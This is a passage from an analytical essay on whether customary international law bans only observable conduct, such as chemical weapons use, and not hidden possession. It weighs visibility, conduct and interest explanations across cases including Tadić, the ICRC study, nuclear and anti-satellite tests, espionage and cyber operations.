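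| Use: Khan Sheikhoun, 2017 | About 3 months | Joint panel blamed Syria after nearly 7 months | None about the sarin |
| Alleged use: yellow rain, 1981 | No good evidence emerged | United States sure from the start | Probable false alarm |
| Possession: Soviet germ weapons | About 17 years | Very high after 1992 | Suspected, but scale missed |
| Possession: Iraqi germ weapons before 1991 | About 10 years | Very high after 1995 | Missed |
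| Alleged possession: Iraq, 2003 | Disproved after about 18 months | High confidence | False alarm |
| Possession: undeclared Syrian munitions | Over 12 years | High, though Russia wanted more checks | Suspected from 2014, but not found |

For gas, the premise holds up well. Outsiders confirmed the three attacks within weeks or months, but took an average of about 13 years to confirm the three hidden arsenals. If the chance of finding an arsenal was the same every year, that average implies a chance of about 8 per cent a year, compared with the 20 per cent assumed in the earlier example of repeated looks.

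These are famous cases, though, not a random sample. The table can't include stocks that nobody found or small gas attacks in remote places that left no survivors. Inspectors also searched Iraq and Syria far more thoroughly than they would search an ordinary country, because both had used gas. The 8 per cent is therefore probably too high for most states.

Attribution, however, is usually easier for possession than for use. Investigators who find a nerve-gas depot on a military base usually know who owns it, but if they find sarin in a bombed town, they still have to work out who dropped it. Both the government and Islamic State used chemical weapons in the Syrian war, so investigators couldn't assume which side was behind an attack. Use can therefore be hard to attribute even when it is easy to see, which the observability explanation tends not to account for.

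Governments can condemn gas warfare as illegal without knowing who is responsible, but punishing it requires a culprit. In March 1984 the UN Secretary-General condemned the use of chemical weapons "wherever and whenever this may occur", although the UN specialists had not identified who used them.

### When an attack looks like an outbreak

Biological weapons fit the premise much less well. People exposed to a germ may not fall ill for days or weeks, by which time the attacker has left and the exposed people may have travelled. Most of the microbes that armies have considered also occur in nature, so laboratory staff who identify anthrax with great confidence may still be unable to tell whether it came from a weapon or an infected animal.

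In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon put salmonella in the salad bars of local restaurants, and 751 people fell ill. Health officials quickly identified the microbe but thought restaurant workers had spread it by accident. They learned it was deliberate about a year later, after the commune's leader publicly accused some of his former aides. This was a crime by a private group in a country at peace, with good laboratories. Investigators in a war zone, with damaged hospitals and refugees on the move, would have a harder time.

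False accusations are easy to make for the same reason. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of releasing a crop pest from an aircraft the year before. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention investigated but could not reach a definite conclusion. The insect was already spreading in the Caribbean, so its arrival in Cuba was weak evidence of an attack.

Investigators can look for signs that an outbreak isn't natural, such as a strain that doesn't belong in the region or a pattern of cases that follows the wind. Meselson's team found such a wind pattern in Sverdlovsk, but it couldn't investigate there until thirteen years after the outbreak, when the government had changed.

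A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how this affects the chance of catching a violator. Outsiders have to notice an event, recognise the weapon and name the right state, so the overall chance is the three chances multiplied together.

| | Notice | Recognise the weapon | Name the right state | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas attack | 95% | 90% | 70% | 60% |
| Germ attack | 95% | 30% | 50% | 14% |
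| Hidden stock | 20% | 90% | 98% | 18% |

In the earlier example, complying with a ban was worthwhile only if a violation had at least a 25 per cent chance of being detected. Here the ban on gas attacks easily meets that threshold, but the bans on germ attacks and hidden stocks do not. Yet customary law forbids germ warfare and, on the usual view, does not forbid possessing germ weapons.

The explanation might still hold if an army gains less from a germ attack, since germs act slowly and can infect its own troops. If the gain from a violation is 4 instead of 5, the threshold falls to 12.5 per cent and the ban on germ attacks just survives. But then it survives largely because germ weapons have low military value, as the interest view would predict. The ban on germs may instead owe its customary status to the ban on gas. The Geneva Protocol covers both, and governments may have gone on treating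 the two as a single rule. That is historically plausible, but it means that a ban on use can become custom even if breaches of it are hard to recognise.

### What Morrow's data add

The political scientist James Morrow has compared how well armies obey different laws of war. According to The New Rambler's *Gaming the Laws of War*, his data cover all wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion to the 1991 Gulf War. He divides each war into pairs of enemies, such as the United States and Japan in the Second World War, and rates how far each side complied with the law on nine issues, including prisoners, civilians, aerial bombing, conduct at sea, and chemical and biological weapons.

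Chemical and biological weapons have the best record of the nine. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009) reports that limits on targeting civilians have generally failed, and that rules on prisoners have worked in some cases but not others. Treaties also seem to matter. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow 2007) finds that democracies are more likely to comply with a treaty if they have ratified it, while ratification makes no difference to how non-democracies behave. When both sides have ratified, each side's conduct depends more closely on the other's.

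*Assessing Variation across Issues* (Morrow, 2014), a chapter of *Order within Anarchy*, links better compliance partly to individuals having less scope to commit violations. A frightened soldier can shoot a prisoner without orders, but a gas attack normally needs special munitions, trained crews and permission from senior commanders.

A breach is stronger evidence of a deliberate policy when it rarely happens without one. Suppose that an army sees at least one of its captured men shot in 95 per cent of wars when the other side's policy is to kill prisoners, and in 80 per cent when its policy is to spare them. If both policies seemed equally likely beforehand, the first shooting raises the probability of a policy of killing prisoners only from 50 to 54 per cent. Now suppose that gas attacks occur in 90 per cent of wars when the policy is to use gas and in 1 per cent when it is not. Starting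 again from 50 per cent, a single attack raises the probability of a policy of using gas to 99 per cent. The first shooting is just as visible to the men who witness it, but their government can infer much less from it about what the enemy has decided.

Morrow's results therefore support a narrower version of the observability explanation, in which states keep rules better when a breach clearly reveals state policy. The results can't establish that this clarity is why states mostly obeyed the ban on using gas. Many of the states in his data had no gas to use, and others held back because their enemies could retaliate. The results also concern obedience, not legal status, and the rules protecting prisoners and civilians are customary law even though armies have often broken them.

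His study also does not compare use with possession, since all nine issues concern how states behave in war. His reasoning would count against secrecy as a complete explanation. Individual soldiers do not keep their own depots of nerve gas, so a depot, once somebody finds it, is about as clear a sign of state policy as a gas attack.

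## Does custom grow from observed acts or from official statements?

The observability explanation assumes that observed acts weigh heavily when lawyers identify a custom. But judges often know little about what armies have done and rely on what governments have said. If statements are enough to make a customary rule, it matters less that a gas attack is easier to see than a stockpile, because a government can condemn either at any time.

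### What the Tadić judges could not find out

Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, was accused of crimes committed against civilians in 1992. He challenged the right of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) to try him, arguing that the laws of war he was charged under covered only wars between states, and that the war in Bosnia was a civil war. In October 1995 the appeals judges therefore had to determine which customary rules apply in civil wars.

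In paragraph 99 the judges warned that it is "difficult, if not impossible" to establish how troops in the field actually behave. Armies normally keep independent observers, often including the Red Cross, away from the fighting. They withhold information about their operations and often release false information to mislead the enemy, the public and foreign governments. The judges concluded that they had to rely mainly on official pronouncements, military manuals and court decisions.

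They did consider some conduct. They noted, for example, that during the Nigerian civil war a firing squad had publicly executed two Nigerian officers for murdering four civilians. But governments hold public executions in order to be noticed, so an execution is much easier to learn about than the thousands of occasions on which soldiers left civilians alone.

This is awkward for the observability explanation, because the judges were talking about conduct in war, which is supposed to be easier to observe than possession. A defender can answer that the judges had trouble measuring how well troops comply, which is harder than noticing a violation. A journalist can find out about one massacre without knowing how often soldiers spare their prisoners. That seems right, but the judges' next step did not require proof of even one violation.

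### An attack the judges did not have to establish

Paragraphs 120 to 124 of the decision are about 1988 reports that Iraq had used gas against its own Kurdish citizens. The Geneva Protocol bans gas "in war", which some people read as covering only wars between states. A government that thought the attacks illegal therefore had to consider whether the ban also applied inside a country.

On 7 September the twelve members of the European Community expressed concern about the "alleged use" of chemical weapons against the Kurds and condemned any use of them. In November Greece, speaking for the twelve at the UN, called for respect for the Geneva Protocol and "other relevant rules of customary international law". The German parliament rejected the view that a government could use gas on its own territory because the Protocol did not expressly forbid it. The US State Department acknowledged doubt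 about whether the Protocol's words "in war" covered internal conflicts, but said that gassing civilians would clearly violate the customary law of such conflicts.

Iraq flatly denied the charge, and on 17 September it reaffirmed that it accepted the Protocol. The Americans asked whether this ruled out using chemical weapons inside Iraq as well as against foreign enemies, and on 3 October the Iraqi foreign minister confirmed that it did.

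Turkey, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Jordan, Bahrain, Kuwait and the Arab League sided with Iraq on the facts and accused the United States of a smear campaign. But as the judges pointed out, this disagreement was not about whether such attacks were legal.

The ICTY judges said they could not express an opinion on whether Iraq had gassed the Kurds, but they still found a general consensus that the ban on using chemical weapons also applies in civil wars. Iraq, its accusers and those who doubted the accusations had all treated the rule as given.

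The reasoning is clever, but the evidence is rather thin. The judges cited the positions of about twenty states, when the UN had nearly 160 members, and six of the states cited had merely not claimed that gassing civilians was lawful. A government may also deny gassing its citizens because the charge is shameful, whatever it thinks of the law. Iraq's answer of 3 October is better evidence than its denial, because in that answer Iraq accepted a limit on what it could do at home. The judges also went further than the State Department, which had mentioned only attacks on civilians. Their own moral view probably also influenced them, since they called it preposterous that states could use a weapon against rebels that they may not use against each other.

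If the judges were right, the observability explanation needs to be revised. A serious accusation can be enough to make governments respond, and their responses can contribute to the law even if they haven't established that an attack took place. UN investigators had already found that Iraq used gas against Iran, which made the Kurdish reports easy to believe. Even a false accusation might be enough. The yellow rain charge was probably a mistake, yet the Soviet Union denied it rather than claiming a right to use toxins.

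This revision weakens part of the original argument, which was that governments would hesitate to speak up about stockpiles because so many allegations would be false. If an alleged use is enough to prompt governments to speak up, an alleged stockpile should be too, and there have been many alleged stockpiles.

### The quarrel over the Red Cross study

The Red Cross study of customary law also relied heavily on written sources. Researchers prepared reports on nearly fifty countries, and the study's team searched the ICRC's archives on nearly forty wars (Maritano 2025, *Twenty years on*).

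The US government objected to the study's method in *A US government response to the International Committee of the Red Cross* (Bellinger and Haynes, 2007), written by the chief lawyers of the State and Defense Departments. They accepted that many of the study's rules were law, but thought the study gave too much weight to military manuals and UN resolutions and too little to what armies do in operations.

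Bellinger and Haynes's best argument is that official documents are ambiguous about the law. A military manual may repeat a rule because a treaty requires it or because the government thinks it is good policy. For example, the United States applies the rules in its manuals to every kind of conflict but does not consider itself legally bound to do so in civil wars. A state may also support a resolution, or decline to break a consensus, for reasons unrelated to law. Bellinger and Haynes therefore wanted separate, positive evidence that states felt legally bound. They objected to the study's statement that sufficiently dense practice generally contains that conviction already.

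Henckaerts, who co-wrote the study, replied in *Customary International Humanitarian Law* (2007) that operations are ambiguous too. An army might bomb a military base or a civilian building, and only the reactions of other states show which is lawful. A lawyer who only counted operations would have to conclude that pillage becomes more lawful as it becomes more common, and would be letting violators "dictate the law".

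He also thought that manuals are more than statements, since they reflect what soldiers learn and mostly do, so one manual can represent many separate acts. The study also looked at operational reports, including American ones from Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War. According to Henckaerts, its authors checked every rule for legal conviction, even where the published commentary doesn't show it, and never used American manuals as evidence of custom in civil wars.

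Henckaerts is more convincing about violations, and Bellinger and Haynes are more convincing about manuals that merely repeat a treaty. But the evidence Bellinger and Haynes prefer would be hard to find for many weapon bans. Few armies have ever had germ weapons ready to use, so there are hardly any operations in which an army visibly chose not to use them. In the 1988 passage that the Tadić judges quoted, the State Department called the customary ban clear without citing any operations.

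Henckaerts has a similar problem with abstention. He counts the continued non-use of blinding lasers as support for the ban on them, but admits that non-use is difficult to quantify when it happens every day in every conflict. States also abstain from possessing germ weapons every day. If uncounted abstention can support a ban on use, it isn't obvious why it can't support a ban on possession. The difference must then lie in what governments say about use and possession.

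The debate remains unsettled. Maritano acknowledges that the study's answers still attract occasional criticism. The researchers who update its database still collect mainly manuals, laws and court judgments, so much of the evidence lawyers can easily look up is what states have written down.

### What governments said about stockpiles

Governments had a good opportunity to condemn stockpiles in January 1989, when 149 states, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Iran and Iraq, met in Paris to discuss chemical weapons. The final declaration, which France circulated in *Letter dated 27 January 1989 from the Representative of France* (Morel, 1989), treats use and possession quite differently.

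The participants "solemnly affirm their commitments not to use chemical weapons and condemn such use." They called for a new convention on development, production and stockpiling as soon as possible. Until then, they asked each state only to "exercise restraint" and act responsibly. A British minister described the outcome to Parliament in the same terms two days later, welcoming the undertaking by all the participants not to use chemical weapons and their support for the talks on a global ban (Hansard, 1989).

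A lack of information or opportunity does not easily explain the difference in wording. The same governments discussed the same weapons in the same document, and they could have declared stockpiles illegal there. By asking for a convention, they implied that no general rule against possession existed yet.

The declaration gives the observability explanation some support, because the participants wanted the new convention to be "effectively verifiable". They also backed UN investigations of alleged gas attacks, but did not make their promise not to use gas depend on such checks. But the wording fits the interests of the two superpowers just as well, since both had huge stocks of gas and neither wanted to give them up before the other did.

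At the time, the United States was publicly accusing Libya of building a chemical weapons factory at Rabta. Libya replied that the factory made medicines, and Iraq had also denied an accusation a few months earlier. But an accusation gives governments an occasion to state a rule only if they are willing to follow it themselves. The United States was producing chemical weapons, and no general treaty forbade this, so it could call the Libyan factory dangerous but could hardly call it illegal.

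### Nixon gives up germ weapons

The United States promised to give up a whole class of weapons before any treaty required it. On 25 November 1969, in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Nixon, 1969), President Richard Nixon renounced the use of biological weapons, limited research to defence, and ordered the Defense Department to recommend how to dispose of the existing stocks. The United States extended this policy to toxins in February 1970. Over the next three years it destroyed its entire stockpile, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*.

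A major military power publicly gave up a weapon though no treaty required it to. Such evidence is scarce today because of the Baxter paradox.

Nixon did not say that the law required it, though. The written version, *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969), presents the measures as decisions, "an initiative toward peace" and an example to others. Nixon said the United States had affirmed even its older promise not to use gas first "as a matter of policy".

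In 1964 the Congolese prime minister announced that the air force would attack only military targets and that the government wished to respect the Geneva Convention. In the Tadić decision, the ICTY judges treated this as a reaffirmation of existing duties rather than as an offer to take on new ones. Nixon's announcement is hard to read that way. International law can hold a state to a public promise, as the International Court of Justice did in 1974 with French statements about ending atmospheric nuclear tests, but such a promise binds only the state that makes it.

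Other states could still have followed with promises of their own, and some might eventually have called possession illegal, but they had little time. Nixon endorsed a British draft treaty in the same speech, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature less than two and a half years later. After that, a government that wanted to renounce germ weapons could join the treaty instead of making its own declaration.

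### Are promises about possession cheaper?

Defenders of the observability explanation can reply that a promise like Nixon's doesn't count for much if nobody can check it. The American case supports them. In 1975 the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, investigated a small amount of shellfish toxin that the CIA had kept despite the president's order. Richard Helms, the agency's former director, testified that he had thought all its biological weapons were at Fort Detrick, an army base. A former colleague thought a small amount might be in one of the CIA's own divisions. If the people running the agency weren't sure where its weapons were, foreign governments had little chance of finding out.

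Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, later wrote that his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement, even though the United States did destroy its military stockpile.

But an unchecked promise, though weaker evidence of conduct, can still be good evidence of what a government accepts as law. A government that says "these weapons are illegal and we have none" may be lying about having none, but it has still conceded that they are illegal. Iraq's denial in 1988 was false, and the Tadić judges could use it anyway. Nixon did not say in his announcement that possession was illegal, and better inspections would not have changed that.

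Promises not to use a weapon are also easy to make in peacetime. Iraq joined the Geneva Protocol in 1931 but still gassed Iranian soldiers in the 1980s. It gave its assurance of October 1988 after the fighting with Iran had stopped, when such a promise was much easier to keep.

By a rough calculation, a false promise not to use a weapon may even be less likely to be exposed than a false promise not to possess it. Suppose a government promises never to use gas but intends to use it in its next war. If the chance of a war is 4 per cent a year, and other states would detect the attack 90 per cent of the time, they have a 3.6 per cent chance each year of exposing the false promise, or about 60 per cent over 25 years. For a government that promises to have no gas but hides a stock, the famous cases suggested a yearly chance of about 8 per cent, or 88 per cent over 25 years. At 2 per cent a year,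 which is perhaps more realistic for an ordinary country, the chance over 25 years is only 40 per cent. Which false promise is more likely to be exposed therefore depends on how often a state goes to war as well as on how well it can hide its weapons.

War publicly tests a promise not to use gas when breaking that promise is most tempting, but a promise not to possess gas faces no such test. Iraq still had gas in 1991 and did not use it against the American-led coalition, although fear of retaliation may well explain its restraint.

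The Paris declaration is also harder to explain if a promise about stockpiles placed no burden on governments, because they promised only not to use the weapons. The superpowers at least had an obvious reason to stop there, since everyone knew they had stockpiles and would have expected them to start destroying them. The best reply for the observability explanation is that other states could have seen whether a state with a known arsenal kept its promise, but that state could not have checked whether they kept theirs.

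## Cases that separate visibility from use

Chemical weapons can't settle the dispute by themselves. A gas attack is visible, harmful and conduct in war, while a hidden stockpile is none of these, so studying gas alone can't show which of the three differences explains why only the ban on use became customary law.

To separate visibility from use, it helps to look at cases such as acts that everyone can see but that attack nobody, and acts against another state that few people see.

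### What each view predicts

| | Others can usually see it | Others usually cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| **Use** | Gas attacks, blinding lasers, targeted killing | Espionage, cyber operations |
| **Not use** | Nuclear tests, anti-satellite tests, supervised destruction of chemical weapons | Secret stockpiles |

Spying and many cyber operations are not uses of a weapon. They belong in the top row only because one state directs them against another, so they are an imperfect substitute for a weapon whose use nobody can see.

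| | Visibility view | Conduct view | Interest view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible use | Customary ban | Customary ban | Ban if the main powers lose little |
| Hidden use | Weak custom or none | Ban about as firm as for visible use | Ban if the main powers lose little |
| Visible, not use | Custom begins to form | No ban without consent | Ban if the main powers lose little |
| Hidden, not use | No custom | No ban without consent | Ban if the main powers lose little |

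The interest view explains every case by states' interests, so its predictions have to be worked out case by case. On this view, states with long testing records would accept a nuclear test ban, states that want to threaten American satellites would refuse a ban on anti-satellite tests, and hardly any government would give up spying or hacking. Bans on chemical weapons stocks and blinding lasers would become custom, because the main powers had lost interest in both kinds of weapon by the 1990s.

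### Nuclear test explosions

A nuclear test is not an attack, but it is hard to hide. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network that detects vibrations in the ground, sound in the sea and the air, and radioactive particles. According to CTBTO (2026), 307 of the planned 337 facilities are operating, and the network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. That is roughly 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, according to another CTBTO statement.

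The treaty behind the network has not come into force, which makes testing a cleaner case than chemical weapons. It had 188 signatures by October 2026, but it takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them haven't. *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) lists six that have signed but not ratified (China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States) and three that have not signed (India, Pakistan and North Korea). Russia had ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

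States have almost stopped testing nuclear weapons anyway. They have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945, over half of them American, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises have had moratoria since the 1990s, and India and Pakistan have had them since 1998. North Korea last tested in September 2017.

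Gautam's conference poster, *Testing Customs*, goes furthest, arguing that custom already forbids nuclear testing. Gautam counts only one state out of 195 that tested in the twenty years to 2019. This makes the case look stronger than it is, because nearly all of the 195 had no bomb to test, and one of the nine nuclear-armed states did test. Gautam also cites a French legal opinion that a complete ban on testing "is part of international law". Spagnolo (2022), in *International Legal Obligations Related to Nuclear Disarmament and Nuclear Testing*, more cautiously suggests that state practice points towards a customary ban and that the nuclear powers' resistance to it is fragile. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on testing* describes explosive testing as "arguably" contrary to custom.

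The case for a customary ban on nuclear testing is weakest on opinio juris, the belief that the law requires restraint. Governments usually call their restraint a moratorium, which suggests that they may end it when they like. Most of them have also signed the CTBT, so they already have a duty not to defeat its purpose before it takes effect. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) points out that in 2016 the five permanent members of the Security Council said a nuclear test would defeat that purpose. Signatories' restraint may therefore reflect this duty rather than custom, so the Baxter paradox arises even though the treaty is not in force. India and Pakistan provide the most useful evidence from outside the treaty, because they never signed it and have not tested for 28 years, but their moratoria are voluntary too.

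Visibility clearly influenced the treaties. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions from outside. They did not ban underground tests, largely because they could not agree on the inspections needed to distinguish a small test from an earthquake. But fallout was also a reason to stop testing in the open air, and Horschig (2025) attributes the norm against testing to scientific, public and strategic pressure. A general halt also suited the United States, which had more test data than anyone else.

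The restraint came under strain in October 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The Department of Energy then said it planned only experiments without a nuclear chain reaction, which the treaty allows. In February 2026 American officials accused China of carrying out a nuclear test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020 and of setting it off in a large underground chamber to weaken the vibrations.

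The CTBTO's network had recorded two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart, but both were far below 500 tonnes and it could not determine what had caused them. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test in satellite pictures. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, from the German research institute SWP, still said that Berlin should take a possible violation seriously. China's ambassador in Vienna firmly denied the charge, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

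The detection threshold creates something close to an experiment, because the same states have made the same promises about explosions above and below 500 tonnes, but other states can reliably identify only the larger ones. None of the five recognised nuclear powers appears to have carried out a large test since 1996, and the Security Council condemned and sanctioned North Korea for its tests. The current accusations against Russia and China all concern small tests. We would expect this pattern if states behave better when others can catch them. But the accusations may be wrong, and the pattern could also arise because small tests are less provocative.

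The detection threshold matters less for the law itself. The Arms Control Association says all five powers understand the treaty to ban any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. Nobody argues that a test is lawful because it is too small to detect.

What governments say about testing doesn't settle whether a ban on it is customary law either. The United States complained that Russia and China had broken their moratoria. China denied the test and did not claim a right to carry it out, which suggests that it accepts some rule, but China has signed the treaty, so the rule could come from the treaty rather than custom. In 2025 the United States was the only country to vote against the UN's annual resolution supporting the treaty, explaining that it was not pursuing ratification. In August, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer,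 2026) quoted the UN's disarmament chief as warning that new tests would "erode decades of restraint", which describes a habit worth keeping more than a legal duty.

### Anti-satellite tests

Destroying a satellite with a missile is at least as visible as a nuclear test, because other countries can track the debris for years. China destroyed one of its own satellites in 2007, creating more than 3,000 trackable pieces of debris. The United States destroyed a failing satellite of its own in 2008, and India carried out a test in 2019. Russia's test in November 2021 forced the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, to shelter in their docked spacecraft.

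Other governments strongly criticized the tests, but mostly as dangerous or irresponsible rather than as violations of a customary rule. In April 2022 the United States pledged to conduct no more destructive tests with missiles launched from the ground, sea or air. More than thirty-five states have since made similar pledges. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly encouraged every state to make such a pledge, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. China and Russia voted against, and India abstained.

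Of the four states that had destroyed satellites this way, the United States gave up further tests and the other three declined to support the resolution. The United States depends more on satellites than any other country, and it had already shown that it could shoot one down. Its pledge did not require it to scrap any missiles. These facts fit the interest view. They also fit the conduct view, since states are accepting the limit one at a time by promising to observe it.

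This counts against the visibility view, because everybody could see the tests and know who was responsible, yet no customary ban has formed. Governments have had decades to call such tests illegal, since the first destructive ones date from the Cold War, although the view's defenders can fairly say that the first pledge is only four years old.

### Espionage

Most states spy, and hardly any admit to particular operations. Some lawyers infer from the amount of spying that custom permits it, even where it would otherwise violate another state's territory or the inviolability of its embassies. In *Out of the Legal Wilderness*, Navarrete and Buchan (2019) accept that spying is old and widespread but reject this inference, applying the rule that secret acts don't count as practice.

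Secrecy has been used to argue against a customary permission to spy. If secrecy stops custom from forming, it should prevent a customary ban as well, and roughly speaking, neither has formed. International law has no general rule against peacetime espionage, though it does have rules about particular acts that spying may involve, such as sending agents across a border or searching a diplomatic bag.

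The law against spying is firmer where spying is easy to see. Under the law of the sea, foreign ships may pass through a country's coastal waters only if their passage is innocent, and passage is not innocent if a ship collects information to the detriment of that country's security. According to Navarrete and Buchan, states have protested when they found ships spying in their waters. A coastguard can see a ship more easily than a ministry can discover that someone is reading its email, which it may never do. This fits the visibility view, though a foreign ship is also physically inside the country's territory, which a hacker usually is not.

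A sharper test came in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for an American intelligence agency, leaked documents that exposed a huge amount of secret spying at once. One listed 38 embassies and other missions as American targets. If secrecy had been the main obstacle to a customary rule on spying, governments now had the information they needed to condemn spying as illegal or claim a right to do it.

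Some called it illegal, but others treated it as routine. France's former foreign minister Bernard Kouchner remarked that "everyone is listening to everyone else", and President Obama said American agencies would keep gathering information about foreign governments, as every other country's did. The Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *Why Silence Isn't (Always) Golden* argues that the public admissions that followed were too "pocketed and piecemeal" to create a customary rule.

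Governments knew in general terms that others were spying on them. In a Security Council debate on American spy planes, Poland called such activities unfortunately normal and asked which country had the right to cast the first stone. Shared guilt probably explains the lack of a ban better than secrecy does, because a government that condemned all spying would have to condemn its own.

The lawyer Michael Schmitt has argued that states hack one another for information so often, and object on legal grounds so rarely, that such hacking can hardly violate sovereignty. One objection, made on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, is that many victims don't know they have been hacked.

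### Cyber operations between states

Some cyber operations shut down power stations, wipe computers or disrupt elections, and the victim usually notices. Identifying the attacker is harder, because attackers can work through computers in several other countries.

In *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018), Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany examined eleven cyber operations that took place after the Tallinn Manual was published in 2013, to see whether states used its rules. The manual is an unofficial guide, written by a group of experts, to how international law applies to cyber conflict. Efrony and Shany found that it was unclear whether states accepted the rules, and that states differed in how much they wanted legal certainty. Governments often said nothing, or condemned an operation without naming a rule it broke.

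Uncertainty about who carried out a cyberattack only partly explains why states avoid describing it in legal terms. In December 2014 the United States publicly blamed North Korea for an attack on the film company Sony Pictures, less than a month after the attack became known. It was confident that North Korea was responsible and imposed sanctions, but President Obama called the attack "cyber vandalism", which is not a category of international law. A state that avoids legal terms keeps more options, including carrying out a similar attack itself.

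Attribution has improved since then. In February 2018 Britain, the United States and several allies blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, malicious software that had spread from Ukraine around the world. In May 2022 a larger group blamed Russia for disabling a satellite internet service at the start of its invasion of Ukraine. Dozens of governments have published their views on how international law applies to cyber operations, and the African Union adopted a common position in 2024. According to Navarrete and Buchan, the American legal adviser Brian Egan had urged states to publish such views because they would make behaviour more predictable.

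These documents agree that existing international law applies online, but they disagree about sovereignty. Britain said in 2018 that it saw no specific rule making every intrusion on another state's sovereignty in cyberspace unlawful. France took a much stricter view a year later. Both countries have offensive cyber forces, so military interest doesn't easily explain the disagreement.

The law is becoming clearer mainly through official statements about hypothetical cases. Better attribution may have encouraged governments to publish these statements, but they could have done so without identifying any violators.

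### Destroying chemical weapons in public view

If giving up a weapon is difficult because other states cannot see it happen, inspections should help. On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed its last declared chemical munition, a rocket filled with sarin, at an army depot in Kentucky. By then, OPCW inspectors had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons that eight countries had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. States had probably never before disarmed on this scale while outsiders watched.

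It is hard to say whether this disarmament produced a customary ban on possession. All eight countries had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which now has 193 members, and promised to destroy their stocks. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside. Even perfectly visible disarmament is weak evidence of custom when the states disarming are bound by a treaty and few states have not joined it, a problem known as the Baxter paradox.

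Destruction of chemical weapons before the Chemical Weapons Convention is weak evidence of a customary ban on possession. In 1985, eight years before the convention opened for signature, Congress ordered the army to destroy most of its old chemical weapons. But the same law tied this to plans for a new generation of chemical weapons, so the United States was replacing its arsenal and plainly did not think international law forbade it to have one.

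A better clue comes from Syria before it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. In July 2012, when most governments had already renounced chemical weapons, a spokesman for Syria's foreign ministry all but admitted that the country had them, saying that it would use them only against an attack from abroad. President Obama warned the same day that Syria's leaders would be held accountable if they used them. Other governments also focused on use, and few, if any, said that Syria was already breaking customary law by having the weapons.

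This is one episode, and a government worried about an imminent gas attack has good reason to talk about the attack. But the visibility view explained the lack of protest by Syria's silence about its stocks, and other governments still didn't call possession illegal after Syria acknowledged having the weapons.

The interest view does not explain this case well either. By 2012, Russia and the United States were both destroying their chemical weapons, so they would have lost little by declaring possession illegal for everyone.

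### A ban that nobody has openly broken

In 1995 states agreed to a protocol on laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. The United States had been developing such lasers, and a Chinese company was offering a portable one for export that year. The protocol forbids states from using these weapons or transferring them to anyone, but not from making or keeping them.

Ten years later the Red Cross study listed the ban on their use as customary, although there had been no confirmed attack to condemn. If the study is right, a ban can become custom without the breaches that the visibility view relies on.

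In partial defence of the visibility view, a soldier blinded by a laser would be hard to overlook, so the lack of reports is fairly good evidence that armies have not used these weapons. That would satisfy the requirement that other states know about the practice, but it wouldn't explain the legal conviction, which came mostly from the negotiations, the treaty and statements that blinding people was abhorrent.

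The case fits the conduct view well, since the study listed a ban on use but did not list one on possession. It also fits the interest view, because the United States cancelled its best-known programme in 1995 and armies could still use lasers to guide bombs, measure distances and damage the enemy's sensors. But the ban's customary status rests on a short period and a large number of documents, and the American criticism of the Red Cross study's method applies to it with some force.

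### Silence about drone strikes

All the explanations need some way to tell whether states that say nothing about an act they can see have accepted it. Targeted killing, in which a state kills a chosen person abroad, often with a drone, illustrates the problem. Since 2002 the United States has carried out many such strikes outside recognised battlefields. Some lawyers concluded from other governments' muted reaction that states were coming to accept a wider right of self-defence.

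Elisabeth Schweiger (2019), in *'Targeted Killing' and the Lack of Acquiescence*, tested this claim against more than 900 UN debates and concluded that the record does not show acquiescence. Some governments had objected openly. When Israel killed the Hamas leader Ahmed Yassin in 2004, eleven of the fifteen Security Council members voted to condemn the killing, and only an American veto stopped the resolution.

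States may also keep quiet about a strike because they depend on the country that carried it out, or because that country won't confirm it. For years the United States did not officially acknowledge its drone strikes in Pakistan, even though journalists were counting them.

This both weakens and supports the visibility view. Making an act visible evidently does not guarantee that governments will put their legal views on record. But silence about a known arsenal, including Syria's chemical weapons, is weaker proof that states consider it lawful than it first appears.

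### Keeping score

| Case | State of the law | Visibility view | Conduct view | Interest view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | Strong norm, custom disputed | Weakly for | Unclear | Weakly for |
| Anti-satellite tests | Pledges, no customary ban | Against | For | For |
| Espionage | No general ban or permission | Weakly for | Weakly against | For |
| Cyber operations | Existing law applies, details disputed | Unclear | Weakly for | Unclear |
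| Chemical destruction | No clear customary ban on possession | Weakly against | Weakly for | Weakly against |
| Blinding lasers | Ban on use listed as custom | Weakly against | For | For |
| Targeted killing | No agreed new permission | Weakly against | Weakly for | Unclear |

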